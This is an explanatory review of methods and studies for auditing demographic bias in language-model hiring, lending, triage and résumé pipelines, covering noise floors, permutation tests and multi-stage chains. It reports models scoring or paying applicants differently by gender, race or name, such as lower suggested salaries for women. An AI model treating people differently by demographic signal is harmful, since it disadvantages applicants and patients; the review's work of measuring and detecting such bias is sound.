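Each condition is a single model call. In the panel condition, one model writes both parts, so there is no real exchange between agents. In the information condition, the model can output a request for something like a reference check, but no tool runs and it never receives the result.

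The conditions may also involve less deliberation than their names suggest. The models had to return only a decision and a score, plus a yes or no on requesting information in the last condition, so they could not write out their reasoning. Some models can reason in a hidden step before they answer. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models tested, has no such step, so the reasoning and panel instructions probably changed only the wording of its prompt. The researchers ran the other three, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, with a low reasoning-effort setting, and it is unknown how much these models deliberated.

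### Why six scores spread further than two

With six names per case, a natural measure of disparity is the spread, the highest of the six scores minus the lowest. Run-to-run noise makes the spread positive even if names have no effect, so a tester has to know how large a spread noise alone would produce.

In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues estimated the noise by submitting the same input twice and taking the difference between the two scores. The spread across six names was about 2.4 times that difference, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. They later realised that the comparison was unfair, because six random scores nearly always have a wider spread than two scores do.

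For example, the rolls of two dice differ by 1.94 on average, while the highest and lowest rolls of six dice differ by 4.12. The gap more than doubles even though the six dice are no more biased than the two.

The general formula follows from asking how often a given point *x* on the scale falls inside the spread. This happens unless all the scores are below *x* or all are above it. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one score is below *x*, then *k* independent scores are all below it with probability *F*(*x*)ᵏ and all above it with probability (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ. Adding up the remaining probability over the whole scale gives the average spread:

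average spread of *k* scores = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ᵏ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ] d*x*

At the middle of the scale, where *F*(*x*) is 0.5, two scores fall on opposite sides of the point half the time. With six scores, at least one falls on each side 97% of the time. For bell-shaped noise, the average spread is 1.128 standard deviations for two scores and 2.534 for six:

2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25

A model that ignored names would therefore appear to have a disparity 2.25 times its noise. This accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 in the earlier draft.

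The same problem affects rates. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) measures the gap between the highest and lowest rates among several groups, each with 20 simulated people. If six such groups all had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 28 percentage points on average. To avoid mistaking this difference for bias, the study simulates the gap that chance would produce.

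### Matching the noise to the spread

To correct the comparison, Morla and colleagues calculate a noise floor for six scores. They submit every version of a case at least twice and record how far each score falls from the average for that version. They then draw six of these deviations at random, scale them to the noise level of the case in question, and take the highest minus the lowest. Repeating this many times gives the average spread to expect from noise alone. Their main measure is:

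disparity ratio = observed spread / spread expected from noise

With the direct instruction, Haiku's hiring scores for the six names had an average spread of 11.6 points out of 100. Rerunning the same application six times would give an expected spread of about 11.8 points, so the names spread the scores no further than noise would (a ratio of 0.98). Without the correction for comparing six scores instead of two, the spread would look more than twice as large as the noise, because two runs of an identical input differ by roughly 5 points.

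Morla and colleagues call each combination of model, domain and condition a cell. Of 40 cells, including some that they later left out of the main results, 32 were above the noise floor in the uncorrected comparison and 10 in the corrected one.

The ratio can become enormous when a model gives nearly the same score every time, because the expected spread is then close to zero. Llama's ratio for hiring with the information instruction was 17.24, although the average spread was only 1.23 points. The researchers set such cells aside.

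They also found 11 cells whose ratios were reliably below 1. Noise alone should produce a ratio of about 1, and a real group difference would usually raise it, so the low ratios suggest that the calculated floor is too high in those cells. Most are in lending and triage, where scores can take only five values. The pooled deviations may not reproduce such discrete scores well. If so, the ratio could hide a small disparity there.

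### Shuffling the group labels

A spread also does not show whether the same group tends to score lowest. These invented scores for three groups show the difference.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide spread, no ordering** | | | | |
| Case 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Case 2 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Case 3 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 | |
| **Small spread, consistent ordering** | | | | |
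| Case 1 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 2 |
| Case 2 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 2 |
| Case 3 | 80 | 81 | 82 | 2 |
| Average | 70 | 71 | 72 | |

In the first set, the scores differ widely but no group does better overall. In the second, the differences are tiny but always favour C over B and B over A. If scores usually varied by 5 points between runs, the differences in the second set would be much smaller than this noise, although they might be the ones that reflect bias.

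Morla and colleagues test for such an ordering by shuffling the group labels:

1. Calculate each group's average score over all the cases, and subtract the lowest average from the highest.
2. Within each case, randomly reassign the six scores to the six groups, then calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

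If names have no effect, any assignment of the six scores to the groups is equally likely, so the shuffles show what chance would produce. The test assumes no particular noise distribution. It also allows for differences between strong and weak applicants, because it shuffles scores only within each case.

In the second invented set, the difference between the highest and lowest averages is 2. A shuffle gives the same difference only if one group comes top in all three cases and another comes bottom in all three, which has a 1 in 36 chance of happening. With 24 cases, even a preference that doesn't show up in many of them can produce a small p-value.

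The spread would be useless in this test. Shuffling the six scores within a case doesn't change the highest or lowest score, so the spread would always be the same.

### What the models did

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. They ran Haiku and Llama in all three domains under all five conditions, and Sonnet and Fable only on hiring with the direct and panel instructions, for a total of 34 cells.

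More deliberation did not lead to a steady rise in disparity. Haiku has the most complete results.

| Condition | Hiring: average spread | Hiring: disparity ratio | Lending: disparity ratio | Triage: disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.6 points | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Length-matched control | 10.2 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Elicited reasoning | 14.6 | 1.02 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Simulated panel | 11.0 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
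| Information request | 13.3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Haiku's hiring scores spread further apart with the reasoning instruction, but its run-to-run noise increased by almost as much. Pan and colleagues similarly found that full written reasoning made individual answers less stable without consistently widening the gap between groups.

Llama's average spread in hiring barely changed, at 2.0 points with the direct instruction, 1.5 with the control and 2.2 with the reasoning instruction. Its ratios across the same three conditions rose from 0.79 to 1.31 to 1.89, mainly because its scores varied less between runs, which lowered the noise floor.

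The two statistical tests picked out different cells. The p-values below are adjusted for testing 34 cells.

| Cell | Disparity ratio | Adjusted p-value for ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, elicited reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct answer | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, direct answer | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, simulated panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
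| Sonnet, hiring, simulated panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |

The first two cells have a wide spread but no consistent ordering, like the first set of invented scores. In the other four, which resemble the second set, White male names had the lowest average score, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. This is the same direction as in Tamkin and colleagues' tests of Claude 2.

The ordering does not become stronger with deliberation either. It was significant for Sonnet under both instructions, for Fable only with the panel, and for Llama only with the direct answer. The researchers did not directly test whether the gap differs between conditions, so these changes in significance may be due to chance.

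In yes-or-no decisions, one of 34 cells fell below the four-fifths threshold. When answering directly, Sonnet advanced applicants with White male names in 24 of 48 decisions (50.0%) and those with Black female names in 31 of 48 (64.6%), an impact ratio of 0.77. One more interview for a White male name would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

### Who has to provide more information

A model could treat groups unequally by asking some applicants for more evidence, even if its final decisions were equal. An employer that compared only selection rates would miss this. In the information condition, researchers can compare how often the model asks each group for more evidence.

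In hiring, Haiku requested more information for 16.7% of applicants with Black female names, 13.3% with Black male names, 10.0% with White male names and 8.3% in each of the other groups. The label-shuffling test showed no evidence of a group difference (p = 0.78). There was also no evidence of one for Haiku in lending or triage, or for Llama in any domain.

These results cannot rule out a difference that would matter to applicants. Haiku's highest and lowest request rates in hiring were 10 and 5 out of 60 calls, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest rate runs from 9.3% to 28.0%. Llama requested information on 42% to 50% of its hiring calls, which suggests that the models interpreted the option to request information very differently.

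A request also had no drawback or benefit in this test, because the model decided immediately and could not use the answer. A real request might delay an application, or produce a document that resolves the doubt in the applicant's favour.

### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence against a large effect is fairly good. The researchers simulated a model that shifted its scores for one group by a fixed fraction of the noise (the standard deviation between runs).

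| Design | Chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations | Chance of detecting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring: 24 cases, 2 runs each | 98% | 66% |
| Lending and triage: 12 cases, 3 runs each | 92% | 48% |
| Recommended: 36 cases, 3 runs each | – | 97% |

For Haiku's direct answers in hiring, 0.5 standard deviations is about 2.3 points out of 100, so the study would often miss a difference as large as those it found in the other models.

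Triage provides weaker evidence than the simulation suggests. Haiku escalated only 18.8% of the cases the researchers wrote as borderline, which left little room for flips. The clinician who reviewed the cases also objected that triage sets priorities and does not turn patients away, so a yes-or-no decision does not fit the task.

The evidence that the models disfavour White male names is suggestive at best. The researchers changed how they corrected for multiple tests after noticing that their original plan counted some data twice. Six cells would have been significant under the original plan, compared with four under the revised one and three under a stricter method. Two other cells, both for Haiku in hiring, came close to significance. White male names scored lowest in one, and Black male names scored lowest in the other, which had the largest gap between groups in the study, at 4.5 points.

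Morla and colleagues also checked whether the ordering recurred in the 12 hiring cases they added later. White male names came last in both the old and the new cases. The researchers give this a p-value of 0.028 (1/36), the chance that one particular group out of six comes last both times. But they had not predicted that White men would come last, and the chance that the same group comes last both times, whichever group it is, is 1 in 6.

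Both sets of cases also used the same 30 names, and five names are too few to represent a group. Ten human raters found Geoffrey Schroeder the hardest name to pronounce. When the researchers removed Geoffrey and Allison Schroeder, White men still came last in three of the four cells. They also removed each name in turn, but measured only how the spread changed, not whether the ordering stayed the same. Repeating the test with many new names would be more convincing than repeating it with more cases. Another audit of language model decisions, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no group differences large enough for it to detect.

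The study also tested the researchers' own theory, the Bias Conduction Framework, which predicts that a system can write fairly but act unfairly, and that disparities grow as designers add components. Morla and colleagues report that neither prediction held for these models. They also corrected several earlier errors, including a near-significant difference in information requests caused by a bug in their code.

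However, the benchmark could hardly have tested either prediction. It records no written reasoning to compare with the decisions, and a longer instruction does not add a component. The lack of a steady rise is therefore evidence only about five prompt wordings.

### Agents that really use tools

A recruiting agent may search a database, read the results and use them to choose its next step. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, argues that evaluators should examine this whole sequence of evidence and actions. Only a few fairness studies have run agents that do such work, and each lacks something a paired test needs.

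In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) recorded every tool that a chest X-ray agent used. The agent answers multiple-choice questions about an image and can call on programs that classify it, mark out organs or write a report. The researchers ran the agent with five language models and compared male with female patients, and patients under 60 with older ones, on accuracy, the order in which the agent used its tools and the wording of the final answer.

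When the agent used the tool that marks out organs, accuracy differed between groups by as much as 50 percentage points. In one dataset, the agent returned to the classifier after displaying an image more often for male patients. But the groups consist of different patients with different images, so differences in their illnesses could explain why the agent took different steps.

Many of the overall accuracy gaps may also be noise. In the researchers' own dataset of 2,000 questions, balanced by sex and age, four of the five models had an age gap between 2.2 and 3.6 points. The researchers reported each gap as an absolute value, so it can't be negative. A model that answers half the questions correctly would have an average gap of about 1.8 points by chance, and more if its answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together. As with the six names, a tester can't treat a positive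 gap as evidence of bias without knowing how large a gap noise would produce.

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tests agents on running computer commands, querying databases, shopping online, doing simulated housework and playing a card game. It assigns a demographic identity to the agent itself, for example by telling the model that it is Asian. The results show whether the assigned identity affects the agent's performance, not whether the agent treats other people fairly.

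The largest change was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when the model was told it was from Africa. The study reports no repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. The comparison condition had no role, so part of the change may come from the extra text. GPT-4o-mini's card-game score fell with all six racial and geographic identities, including White. A neutral role of the same length would have controlled for the extra text.

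*Lumen-bench* (2026) examines a more direct kind of discrimination, in which a user asks an agent to filter applicants by gender or ethnicity. The agent's general-purpose tools include one for processing candidates, which is harmless when it filters by qualifications. Testers cannot distinguish the two uses by counting tool calls alone, so they have to record the exact settings of each call.

### How much an agent varies by itself

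Recording everything creates another problem, because an agent's steps can change even when the case doesn't. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent five times on each of 50 tasks in a medical records system. Two of the researchers had also worked on AgentFairBench. With Llama 3.1 8B at an ordinary level of randomness, the sequence of steps differed between runs in all 50 tasks. The agent placed orders in 43 tasks, and in 28 of those, the recorded value, the dose or the substance to be measured changed between runs.

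A tester who compared one run for Emily with one for Lakisha would therefore almost always find a difference. To learn whether the name affects the steps, the tester would need to run each version many times and compare how often a particular step occurs.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in an agent built for fairness testing. The agent assesses a patient, orders tests, receives results, reconsiders, prescribes treatment and writes up the case. Test results come from a fixed list, so two versions of a patient who get the same tests get the same results. On 16 unchanged cases, Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions differed between two runs 8.7% of the time on average. Across six models, this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

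The study also shows why comparing flip rates with this noise is a poor way to detect bias. Suppose a model says yes to one version of a case with probability *p* and to the other with probability *q*. One run of each gives a flip with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which can be rewritten as:

expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (*p* − *q*)²

If the probabilities for the two versions are 50% and 60%, two runs of the same version disagree 50% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, or 49% on average. The flip rate between the versions is 50%. The 10-point rate gap adds only one point to the flip rate because most of the flips in each direction are noise. A flip rate no higher than the noise does not show equal treatment, so testers should check the direction of the flips with McNemar's test.

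The researchers tested demographic changes only in a small pilot with four patients. Rerunning the same description changed 5 of 24 decisions, and no demographic change altered more than 6, so they rightly don't claim to have found an effect. They had also reworded one of the reference patient's prompts, which invalidated some of the comparisons.

### What a full test would need

None of these studies combines a working tool, cases that differ only in the demographic signal, and enough repeated runs to measure noise. A test of information requests could start from the environment in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which uses records of real emergency patients with chest pain. An agent sees what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, then pays a set price for each further piece of evidence until it makes a diagnosis or reaches 20 steps. The study does not test for bias, but a researcher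 could submit each patient's record under different names and compare how much evidence the agent buys.

A name would be a better signal than sex in this setting, because sex can legitimately affect the diagnosis of chest pain. The same request should return the same result for every name, so that any difference comes from the agent. If the records lack a test because the doctors never ordered it, the result should be missing for every version of that patient.

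The tester could then compare the total cost of the evidence, the share of runs that include a particular test, and the accuracy of the diagnosis. The tester needs accuracy to interpret the other two, because an agent that orders more tests for one group may be taking those patients more seriously or making them wait longer for the same answer.

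## Chains in which one stage feeds the next

Hiring software often divides screening into stages. One program may extract facts from a résumé, another may score them, and a third may choose whom to interview. Small gaps between two groups at each stage can add up to a large gap by the end.

### How gaps multiply

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. At each of three stages, half of the remaining A applicants pass, but only about 45% of the remaining B applicants do.

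| Stage | A: entered → passed | B: entered → passed | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction | 1,000 → 500 | 1,000 → 450 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Scoring | 500 → 250 | 450 → 203 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| Shortlisting | 250 → 125 | 203 → 91 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| **Whole chain** | 1,000 → 125 | 1,000 → 91 | 0.73 | 2.4 |

Every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole chain fails it because the stages' selection-rate ratios multiply to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, which is below 0.8. An auditor who examined only the scoring or shortlisting stage would not find a statistically significant gap (a *z* of at least 1.96), partly because fewer applicants remain to compare. The rate gap also shrinks from 5 percentage points after the first stage to 3.4 at the end, so an auditor who tracked only that gap would think the later stages had helped.

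A later stage can also offset an earlier one. Suppose a skills filter passes 50% of A and 35% of B, and an interview stage then passes 40% of the remaining A applicants and 56% of the remaining B applicants. About 20% of each group gets through:

B's overall rate / A's overall rate = (0.35 / 0.50) × (0.56 / 0.40) = 0.70 × 1.40 = 0.98

The filter fails the four-fifths rule against B and the interview fails it against A, yet the chain as a whole passes. Multiplying the stage ratios gives the ratio for the chain only if both stages divide B's rate by A's. The usual impact ratio divides by the rate of the most-selected group at each stage, which would give 0.70 and 0.71 here and a misleading product of 0.50. The balanced total does not help the B applicants whom the filter rejected, because they never reached the interview, which favoured their group.

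### What the multiplication assumes

The product is exact if every stage removes people and each stage's rates are calculated only from the people who reached it. It does not apply to a stage that only adds points to a total.

A vendor that tests its product alone may use a full pool of applicants instead of only those who would have passed the earlier stages. Multiplying ratios from such tests requires assuming that, within each group, passing one stage does not change a person's chance of passing the next. This assumption fails when two stages use identical criteria, because everyone who passes the first also passes the second. Two ratios of 0.9 then give 0.9 overall instead of 0.81.

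Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Liu & Wang on LLM Screeners* (2026) presents a study in which seven models from four vendors judged 800 synthetic résumés. Models from different vendors tended to reject the same applicants. A second model in a chain may therefore remove fewer of the remaining applicants than its results on a full pool would suggest.

Differences in how much the stages overlap can also create a gap between groups that neither stage has alone. Suppose two stages each pass half of each group when tested separately. In group A, the stages pass mostly the same people, and 40% of the group passes both. In group B, they pass mostly different people, and only 20% of the group passes both. Each stage has an impact ratio of 1, but the two together have a ratio of 0.5.

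### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this problem mathematically. They mainly use a standard called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances:

|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*)

Here *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are the chances that people *u* and *v* get a favourable decision, and *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. In a paired test, the two versions of a résumé do not differ in any relevant way, so *D* is 0 and the chances should be equal.

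Dwork and Ilvento prove that two classifiers can each be fair alone but unfair when they compete for the same person. In their example, a website has room for one advert, and an employer and a seller of household goods each decide whether to bid for a visitor's attention. Suppose the seller wins whenever both bid. Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and the employer bids on each of them 50% of the time. The seller bids on Ana 60% of the time and on Ben 20%, because Ana buys more household goods.

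- Ana's chance of seeing the job advert = (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 20%
- Ben's chance of seeing the job advert = (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 40%

Ben sees the job advert twice as often as Ana, although the employer treats them identically and the seller has a commercial reason to treat them differently. Dwork and Ilvento propose picking one advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, before either advertiser decides whether to bid. This leaves the space empty more often, but with even odds, Ana and Ben would each see the job advert 25% of the time.

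When a person must pass every stage of a chain, the chain as a whole can fail a fairness standard that each stage meets. Suppose the standard allows two similar applicants' chances of passing to differ by up to 10 percentage points. One applicant has a 90% chance at each of two stages, and the other has an 80% chance. If the results of the two stages are independent, their chances of passing both are 81% and 64%, a difference of 17 points.

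These results show that a chain of fair stages can be unfair, but not that it always will be. Stages that look unfair can also combine into a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of individual components are not a safe basis for judging the whole system fair or unfair.

In a chain of language models, a later stage often reads text that an earlier stage wrote. A scoring model might give identical texts identical scores and still produce a gap between men's and women's scores if the model before it describes the two groups differently.

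### Finding the stage that causes a gap

A paired test of the whole chain can reveal a gap but not its source. To find the source, a researcher can change the group signal at one stage while holding the others fixed, and then swap the text that passes between them. For a chain in which one model writes a résumé and another screens it, the procedure has three steps:

1. The writing model produces a résumé for a man and another for a woman from the same facts.
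2. The researcher removes names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from both texts.
3. The screening model judges each text twice, once with the label "male" and once with the label "female".

Repeating this for many applicants gives four interview rates. The figures below are invented.

| | Label "male" | Label "female" |
|---|---|---|
| **Text written for a man** | 50% | 46% |
| **Text written for a woman** | 47% | 40% |

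In normal use, the text and the label match, so the chain's gap is 50 − 40 = 10 points. The other two cells help to explain it:

- effect of the label on the man's text = 50 − 46 = 4 points
- effect of the text under the male label = 50 − 47 = 3 points
- remainder = 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 points

The remainder arises because the female label takes off 4 points when the text was written for a man but 7 points when it was written for a woman. Neither stage alone produces it. If the screening model treated all applicants as it treats men, the gap would fall by 7 points, to 3. If the writing model wrote every résumé as it does for men, the gap would fall by 6 points, to 4. Adding the two separate reductions would therefore overstate the total gap.

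The writing model should produce several texts for each gender, so that the researcher can see how much rewriting alone changes the decision. In longer chains, the number of combinations to test doubles with each stage where the demographic signal can enter, so three such stages require 2³ = 8 combinations.

### When AI writes the résumé and AI screens it

*Automating inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2026, separated writing from screening. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that the researchers used six models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, an average of 60 per occupation from each model.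 The researchers varied the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept everything else the same. They then asked the models to rate the candidates and suggest a salary.

Résumés written for women more often emphasised friendliness, helpfulness towards colleagues and willingness to take on extra duties, qualities that seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to guess the gender from the remaining words. It was right 81% of the time, whereas random guessing would be right about 50% of the time if the résumés were evenly divided between men and women. Deleting the name just before the screening stage would therefore be too late, because the writing model has already used it in deciding what to emphasise.

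The 81% figure applies only to these AI-written texts. It does not measure how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out. But résumés that people write themselves may also reveal their gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research suggesting that employers infer gender from other clues when the name is missing.

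The average difference in scores between men and women was almost zero, but the results by occupation were quite different.

| Occupations | Women's scores compared with men's |
|---|---|
| At most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| More than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| All 98 | Almost no difference |

In a simulation of the first round of hiring, women's chance of making the shortlist was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's in occupations with fewer than 10% women. A small difference in scores can have this effect when many applicants are close to the cutoff. If scores followed a bell curve and half of all applicants made the shortlist, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores would produce a 4.8-point gap. The same gap would give an impact ratio (women's shortlisting rate divided by men's) of 0.90 if half of the men made the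 shortlist, but 0.52 if a tenth did.

Both the writing stage and the screening stage contributed to the bias. The models gave the same document different scores when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the wording of the AI-written résumés also affected the scores. Giving the writing models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in wording, but the bias in scoring remained.

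Instructions did not reliably correct the bias either. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries for women that were 1.6% lower on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When the researchers used names to signal gender instead, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 tended to suggest higher pay for them.

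The researchers registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Two other studies also support the pattern by occupation:

- Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several open models 332,044 real job adverts and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get a callback. Women received fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in female-associated ones. Most of the models favoured men overall, so the average did not hide the bias there.
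- Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs. Women applying for jobs such as truck driver scored higher when presented as men, and men applying for jobs such as nursing scored higher when presented as women. Because the rest of the CV stayed the same, these differences arose at the screening stage.

Carrasco Farré suggests that the cancelling effects explain why earlier studies disagreed, but they are probably only part of the explanation. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from IT workers, who are mostly men, and found that models favoured women. They used different models from Carrasco Farré and signalled gender mainly through names, and either difference might matter.

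Stanford (2025) describes an earlier study of a similar chain, published in *Nature*, in which age also affected the results. Starting from the same information for both, ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women younger and less experienced than men, and it gave higher ratings to older men. An audit of gender alone could miss a disadvantage that affects mainly older women.

### Summaries that leave out the name

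A model can also summarise an applicant's résumé for a recruiter or another model to use in making a decision. *Bias in the Tails* tested this step. The researchers built 1,073 synthetic résumés from official US descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real job postings. They gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Four models from 2024 wrote 982,656 summaries.

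Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The instructions required neutral pronouns. Only 0.4% of the summaries included the applicant's first name, and none included a surname or a gendered pronoun. Almost any effect of the name on a later stage therefore had to come through the summaries' wording.

Average summary length differed by less than one token between groups, and the summaries were almost equally positive in tone on average. The factual sentences remained mostly accurate. The assessments varied more, especially in a minority of cases and in the three open models.

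In one example, Llama described a chief executive's "ability to direct staff" under an Asian female name and "staff management" under a Black male name. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the two versions 0.08 and 0.90. Few people would see such a large difference, so scores like these are weak evidence of harm unless the later decision changes too.

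The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, based on the original résumé, the assessment sentence alone or the whole summary. Gemma had written the summaries. Each condition covered 5,000 applicants under all eight names. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if *k* versions score at least 6, the flip rate for that applicant is:

flip rate = *k*(8 − *k*) / 28

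For example, if six of the eight versions pass, 12 of the 28 pairs flip, or 43%.

| Rating model | Text it rated | Average spread across eight names | Spread of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 points | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Assessment sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
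| Gemma | Assessment sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the models rated résumés directly, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When the models were given only the assessment sentence, the group difference disappeared for GPT-4o-mini and became negligible for Gemma, but flips became much more common. This stage would pass an audit based on impact ratios, even though an applicant's result depended more on which name the summarising model had been given.

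The evidence against whole summaries, which employers are more likely to use, is weaker. Compared with rating résumés directly, using whole summaries lowered the flip rate with one rating model and raised it with the other. The clearest sign of a problem comes from the tenth of applicants whose assessment sentences varied most. Of these applicants, 15.2% had a rating spread of at least 2 points with whole summaries, compared with 7.2% with résumés. The assessment seems to have influenced the rating even when the rating model also had the facts.

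The large overlap with run-to-run noise makes it less certain that the models were reacting to race or gender. The researchers argue that demographic contrast matters because swapping names between racial groups caused large shifts more often than swapping names within a group. However, the male and female names in each racial group shared a surname, so swaps within a group changed only the first name, while swaps between groups changed both the first name and surname. The larger edit could explain some of the difference.

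An employer could reduce the problem by having the summarising model extract facts and leave the assessment to a later stage. The researchers also suggest summarising the same résumé twice under the same name and having a person review the case if the two assessments differ sharply. This check would catch about three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a name swap, without the employer needing to know anyone's race or gender.

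### Screening through an exchange between two agents

Stages can also pass messages back and forth. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compares ordinary screening, in which one model call reads both the résumé and the job posting, with an exchange between two agents. The candidate's agent sees only the résumé, and the employer's agent sees only the posting. The employer's agent asks about the job's requirements, and the candidate's agent answers with evidence from the résumé. Fixed rules then turn their changing scores into a pass or a fail.

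The test used 200 job postings, each with a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé. Gao and Jiang ran it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Passed with one call | Passed with two agents | Passed only with one call | Passed only with two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.0% | 35.5% | 15 | 24 |

With Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by only 1.5 points, a net gain of nine applications, but the decision changed for 39. Lowering the passing score for the one-call method would not have the same effect, because it could only turn fails into passes.

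The researchers then adjusted the one-call cutoff so that both methods passed similar numbers of applications, and looked for borderline applications that passed in all three runs. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed every time with one call and 36 with two agents, but only 24 did so with both methods. With Opus 4.7, the figures were 28, 20 and 12.

Some of the two-agent method's selections were also less repeatable. When the researchers reran it, 34 of the 36 applications that both methods had passed consistently again passed all three times, compared with only 11 of the 20 that the two-agent method alone had passed consistently. The decline was clear for GPT-5.5 but uncertain for Opus 4.7, and the researchers do not conclude that two-agent screening is less reliable in general.

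The results show that one-call screening and a two-agent version built on the same model select different people, so an audit of the first cannot be assumed to hold for the second. They do not show a demographic gap. Gao and Jiang did not analyse any demographic groups or control for indirect signals such as university prestige, and they say their data are unsuitable for claims about fairness.

The design would suit a paired test. The employer's agent never sees the résumé, so the applicant's name can affect it only through what the candidate's agent writes. A researcher could give the candidate's agent the same résumé under the names Emily and Lakisha, record its messages, and check whether it defends Emily's experience more forcefully.

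Such a test should cover the filter that runs before the agents' exchange. If a résumé's skills list includes fewer than 10% of the required skills by name, the system rejects the application without calling a model. The filter rejected 203 of the 600 applications. If members of one group more often describe the same skills in other words, the filter could create a gap between groups that wouldn't appear in any record of the agents' conversation.

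### Rankings in an applicant tracking system

Many employers manage applications with an applicant tracking system, which can rank candidates against a job description. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tests a chain modelled on such a system. Most of the researchers work for the Indian arm of the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In the chain, a language model puts résumés and job descriptions into a standard structure. A second model turns each into a list of numbers, and the system ranks candidates by how closely their numbers match the job's.

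Language models also wrote the test résumés. They first left out demographic information, then added one signal at a time of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability, without changing the qualifications. The example covered 5 jobs, 100 base candidates and 10 versions of each, including an unaltered baseline. Nine measures for each version gave 90 results.

Score changes and the share of shortlisted candidates who kept their place stayed within the researchers' tolerance for every version. Results were borderline for the average number of places candidates moved in the ranking and for a measure of whether the most suitable candidates appear near the top.

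Ranks can change even when scores barely do. If 20 candidates have match scores spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.81, raising one score by 0.005 moves that candidate up about ten places. The change in rank matters if a recruiter reads the list from the top, but not if everyone on the shortlist gets an interview.

The borderline results are poor evidence of bias. The average rank change ignores direction, so random movement also increases it. One of the borderline results occurred in the baseline, where no demographic signal could have caused it. Such a result could mean that the ranking model is inaccurate or that the threshold is too strict.

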